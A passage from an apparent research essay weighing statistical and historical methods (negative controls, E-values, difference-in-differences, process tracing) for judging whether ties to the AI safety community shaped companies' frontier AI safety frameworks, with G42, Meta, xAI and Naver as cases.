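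The result also depends on how Meta and xAI are classified. Meta's framework mentions automated AI research, but only as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities. If that counts, six late adopters cover the distinctive dangers, and the probability that chance would produce the pattern rises to 38%. On the other hand, xAI still had ties to the safety community when it wrote its framework. Moving it to the strongly tied group means that all four companies in that group cover the dangers, compared with four of the other eight, which lowers the probability to about 14%.

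G42 counts against the view that ties to the safety community lead companies to cover these dangers. METR and SaferAI helped write its framework, yet it covers neither danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, lists automated AI research among its hazardous capabilities, so G42 could easily have included it. G42 may have thought its models too weak for this to matter, or its advisers may have put biology and hacking first. Either way, help from safety nonprofits did not ensure that G42 covered the dangers most distinctive to those groups' concerns.

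The design's weakest point is that these dangers aren't entirely distinctive to the safety community. Magic builds coding models, so automated AI research is close to its ordinary business. A US national security memorandum required the government's AI institute to test whether models can automate the development of other dangerous models. Amazon may have taken the idea from its rival Google DeepMind, since the first version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered machine learning research. METR also published a comparison of the pioneers' frameworks in August 2024, months before seven of the late adopters published their own frameworks.

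The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, and it counts automated AI development as one source of that risk. But the Code can't explain much of the table, because METR found both dangers in all nine late adopters' frameworks in March 2025, when the Code was still a draft. Future frameworks will be weaker evidence of community influence, because a company's lawyers could add loss of control to comply with the Code without knowing about the safety community.

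If Amazon took the idea from Google DeepMind, that was probably spillover from the community. Such borrowing makes the table less useful for estimating the effect of a developer's own ties, but not for studying the community's total influence.

### Negative controls

A related check is to compare developers on an outcome that community ties should not affect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains the method for medical researchers. A negative control outcome is one that the suspected confounders affect but the treatment doesn't. If the treated and untreated groups still differ on it, something other than the treatment is causing the difference.

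For example, *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC* compares two immunotherapy treatments for liver cancer and uses knee arthritis as a negative control, because neither treatment should affect it. If patients on one treatment developed more arthritis, they were probably older or heavier to begin with, and the comparison of their cancer outcomes would be suspect too.

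For AI developers, the control should be a practice that depends on a company's budget, legal staff and willingness to publish, but not on its ties to the safety community. Reporting data center electricity use might qualify. If developers with strong ties led by 20 points on dangerous capability testing and by 15 on electricity reporting, a general habit of openness would probably explain much of their lead in testing.

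Subtracting 15 from 20 and crediting ties with the remaining five points would be wrong, because it assumes that openness raises both scores by the same amount. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call this kind of assumption restrictive and probably unrealistic.

Unlawful discrimination can serve as a rough negative control in METR's list of dangers. Cohere and NVIDIA cover it and none of the three pioneers does, so the pioneers apparently don't just list every danger they can think of. But only two of the twelve frameworks cover it, so three developers picked at random would all leave it out 55% of the time. As Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out, a control that shows no difference can't prove there is no confounding, especially in a small sample.

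Whether a framework covers discrimination may not be a valid control. Safety researchers on staff might steer the framework toward catastrophes and away from everyday harms, in which case ties to the safety community would affect that coverage. Energy reporting seems less likely to have this problem, though a researcher would have to check that safety staff had no say in it.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

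Researchers who can't measure a confounder can still calculate how strong it would need to be to explain a result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a simple limit. In the present case it involves two numbers:

- *A* is how many times more common the confounder is among strongly tied developers than among weakly tied ones.
- *B* is how many times more likely the confounder makes a developer to cover the distinctive dangers.

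*largest ratio the confounder can produce alone = (A × B) ÷ (A + B − 1)*

The pioneers cover the distinctive dangers 1.8 times as often as the late adopters (100% against 56%). To explain all of that, a confounder could have any of these combinations:

| *A* | Smallest *B* that would be enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Extremely large | 1.8 |

The E-value summarizes the table in one number, the strength a confounder needs if *A* and *B* are equal:

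*E-value = 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 3.0*

A confounder weaker than this in one respect can still explain the result if it is stronger in the other, but both numbers must be at least 1.8. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used an early form of this reasoning to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as other people, the E-value is about 19.5, and it is hard to think of a hidden trait that strong.

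Closeness to the capability frontier could plausibly reach the values in the table. All three pioneers were near the frontier in 2025, but only two of the nine late adopters, Meta and xAI, were, so *A* is 4.5. Closeness would then explain the whole difference if it made a developer about 2.3 times as likely to cover the distinctive dangers.

Among the late adopters, being near the frontier doesn't appear to have made developers more likely to cover loss of control or automated AI research. Of the two near the frontier, xAI covers these dangers and Meta doesn't. Four of the other seven (57%) cover them.

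But this conclusion reverses if one sentence in Meta's framework, a passing mention of automated AI research, counts as coverage. Both late adopters near the frontier then cover the distinctive dangers, and closeness to the frontier makes coverage 1.75 times as likely. The ratio between pioneers and late adopters also falls to 1.5. A confounder with *A* at 4.5 and *B* at 1.75 can produce a ratio of exactly 1.5, so capability could explain the entire gap.

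*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Chance alone would produce the observed pattern a quarter of the time, so an ordinary confidence interval here would include a ratio of 1. The E-value for that limit is therefore 1, which means the interval is consistent with no effect even without confounding.

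They also warn that when three or four important confounders are known and unmeasured, the data probably can't answer the question. Developers' ties correlate with founders' beliefs, openness, capability and jurisdiction, and the simple ratio adjusts for none of them. Sensitivity analysis would be more useful once a study had adjusted for most of these and only one doubtful confounder remained.

### Following one developer as its ties change

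Comparing a developer with its own past removes any confounder that stays the same, such as its home country or a founder's long-held beliefs. Researchers can then subtract the change at other developers over the same period, to allow for summits, better test sets and other influences that reach everyone. This is called difference-in-differences:

*effect of the new tie = change at the developer that gained it − average change at developers whose ties stayed the same*

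Meta is one example, because METR counted how many of its nine common elements Meta's framework contained both before and after Alexandr Wang arrived in 2025.

| | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Average of the other eight late adopters | 6.1 | 6.6 | +0.5 |

The estimated effect is half an element. The element Meta gained was a commitment on when and how often to test, which is at least relevant to dangerous capability testing. G42 and Microsoft already had all nine elements in March, so they could not gain any. Leaving them out raises the average change among the remaining companies compared with Meta to 0.67 and cuts the estimate to a third of an element. NVIDIA accounts for half of those companies' gains.

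Some of these changes may reflect METR's coding rather than changes in the text, because different readers can judge the same passage differently. xAI is also a poor choice for the comparison group, since it was losing safety-minded founders that year. Its count still rose from five to six, as it gained conditions for halting deployment and an accountability provision but lost its commitment on the timing of tests.

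Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, which here means that without the new tie, Meta's framework would have changed by the same amount as the others' did. Researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the treatment, but Meta published its first framework only in February 2025, so there is no earlier trend to check.

When a developer changes several things at once, the parallel-trends assumption fails even if the earlier trends look parallel. Suppose a developer goes from testing for two dangers to testing for six after hiring safety researchers, while others go from three to five. The estimated effect of the hiring is two extra dangers tested. But if the developer also reached the frontier that year, and would therefore have tested for three more dangers even without the new staff, the hiring accounts for only one. Meta changed its leadership, staff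 and release policy within a year, and subtracting other companies' trends doesn't separate the effects of those changes.

A much better comparison would use a change in a developer's ties to the safety community that happened for reasons unrelated to its approach to safety. For example, a safety researcher might join a company because a spouse found a job nearby, or leave because of illness. Firings are less useful, because managers who fire safety researchers may also have changed their minds about testing.

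Even a perfect comparison of this kind could measure only the effect of a developer's own ties to the safety community, because the subtraction removes any influence that developers share. If Meta's new staff also led rivals to improve, the subtraction would remove part of the effect of Meta's own tie.

### Reconstructing how a company wrote its framework

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events, such as a government's decision to go to war. They ask what evidence should exist if each possible explanation were true, then look for it. For a safety framework, the evidence would include drafts, acknowledgements, borrowed wording and the testimony of people who were there.

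Some evidence works as a hoop test, which an explanation has to pass to remain plausible. If METR influenced the content of G42's framework, the two must have been in contact before G42 published it. G42 credited METR and SaferAI in the press release announcing the framework, which shows that they were. Passing this test proves little, since a company can consult advisers and ignore their advice.

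Other evidence is a smoking gun, which strongly supports an explanation if found but means little if absent. An example would be a draft showing that METR's staff wrote a passage G42 later published. xAI's framework comes close, since it states that the company built its set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. That is strong evidence about who helped design the test, although xAI might have used a different test without SecureBio.

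The same fact can be a hoop test for one claim and weak evidence on another. If G42 had copied METR's whole template, its framework would include automated AI research. It doesn't, which rules out that claim, but the omission is only weak evidence against the more modest claim that G42 used parts of the template.

#### Odds that G42 used METR's template

The wording offers some support for the modest claim. Both texts call the abilities they watch for "hazardous", whereas other developers mostly use terms such as "critical". Both also point out that biological design tools, which are AI systems for designing things like proteins, may need extra precautions. Such evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

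*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if G42 used the template ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)*

The figures below are illustrative guesses, starting from even odds.

| Evidence | Chance if G42 used the template | Chance if it didn't | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared term and shared point about design tools | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 |
| No mention of automated AI research as a danger | 20% | 40% | 3 to 1 |

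The omission is only weak evidence against G42 having used the template, because G42 would also have found automated AI research in the pioneers' frameworks if it had copied those instead. The final odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% probability that G42 used the template.

A sceptic could reasonably argue that people who write about biological risk often mention design tools, so the shared details are only twice as likely if G42 used the template. The final odds would then be even. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, accept that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but argue that writing them down shows where people disagree. Here the disagreement is about how common remarks on design tools were, which a researcher could check by reading other documents from the time.

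It is also uncertain whether G42 borrowed from METR or METR from G42. METR's template cites work from December 2024, and G42 published its framework in February 2025, so METR may have added what it learned from helping G42. A dated early copy of the template would settle this.

#### Rival explanations and unreliable witnesses

The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) links the framework to G42's promise in Seoul and to the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement from the 2023 summit in Britain. Such promises may have affected only whether and when G42 published, so a researcher should trace the decision to publish separately from the choice of content.

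Companies' accounts need checking against the documents. In its press release, G42 announced thresholds for the risks of autonomous decision-making, but in its summary of the framework, it describes autonomous operation only as a "potential future" addition. Nonprofits' accounts are not fully reliable either, because their funders want to hear that the nonprofits had influence.

Borrowed wording can also mislead. Magic and Anthropic both describe a danger threshold as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective" scaling, though Magic adds the word "compute". The match seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but METR quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that came out after Magic first published, so either company could have copied the other, or both could have used a third text.

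Tracing where a framework's wording came from will become harder, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain and mostly follows the EU Code. A company whose framework uses similar language may have copied METR, the Code or another company. Details that METR added are the most useful clues. For example, METR sets its cyber threshold at a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The Code doesn't prescribe that definition, so the same figures in a later framework would probably have come from METR, directly or through another company.

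Process tracing is weakest where companies keep their records private. Researchers may also find more evidence about the companies most willing to talk, which are probably the ones with the strongest ties. Evidence that METR suggested a test does not show that the company would have skipped it otherwise. To check that, a researcher would want to see what the company planned before METR got involved.

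### Which design to use with a dozen developers

The table ranks the designs by how much they could show with so few developers.

| Design | Effect of own ties | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process tracing | Yes, for one developer at a time | Partly, if the records extend to governments and rivals |
| 2. Distinctive content | Weak evidence, from the gap between groups | Some evidence about which dangers developers cover |
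| 3. Change within one developer | Yes, if a tie changes by itself | No |
| 4. Sensitivity analysis | Shows only how fragile a gap is | No |

Process tracing comes first because it doesn't need many developers. A single email can be decisive, whereas reclassifying Meta can change the result of a group comparison among twelve companies. Distinctive content comes second mainly because it suggests where to look. The before-and-after design could move ahead of it if a developer's ties changed while little else did, but no known case qualifies.

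Dated drafts would be the most useful record, especially if they include comments with the commenters' names. A developer's test plans from before its first contact with a safety nonprofit would be nearly as valuable, since they are the closest thing to a record of what it would have done alone. METR could also list which developers asked for help with their frameworks and when, if those companies agreed. To measure total influence, researchers would need the drafting papers of the Seoul commitments and the EU Code.

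Companies are unlikely to release such papers soon, but they might agree to deposit them in an archive that opens after ten years, when the commercial secrets would be out of date. Lawsuits may make some public earlier.

Naver would be a good company to start with. It has few obvious links to the safety community, and it published its framework soon after the Seoul summit. The framework covers loss of control but not cyberattacks, which would be an unusual choice if Naver wrote it mainly because of commercial worries. Earlier drafts might show whether the idea came from METR, the ministers' statement in Seoul, another company's framework or Naver's own engineers.
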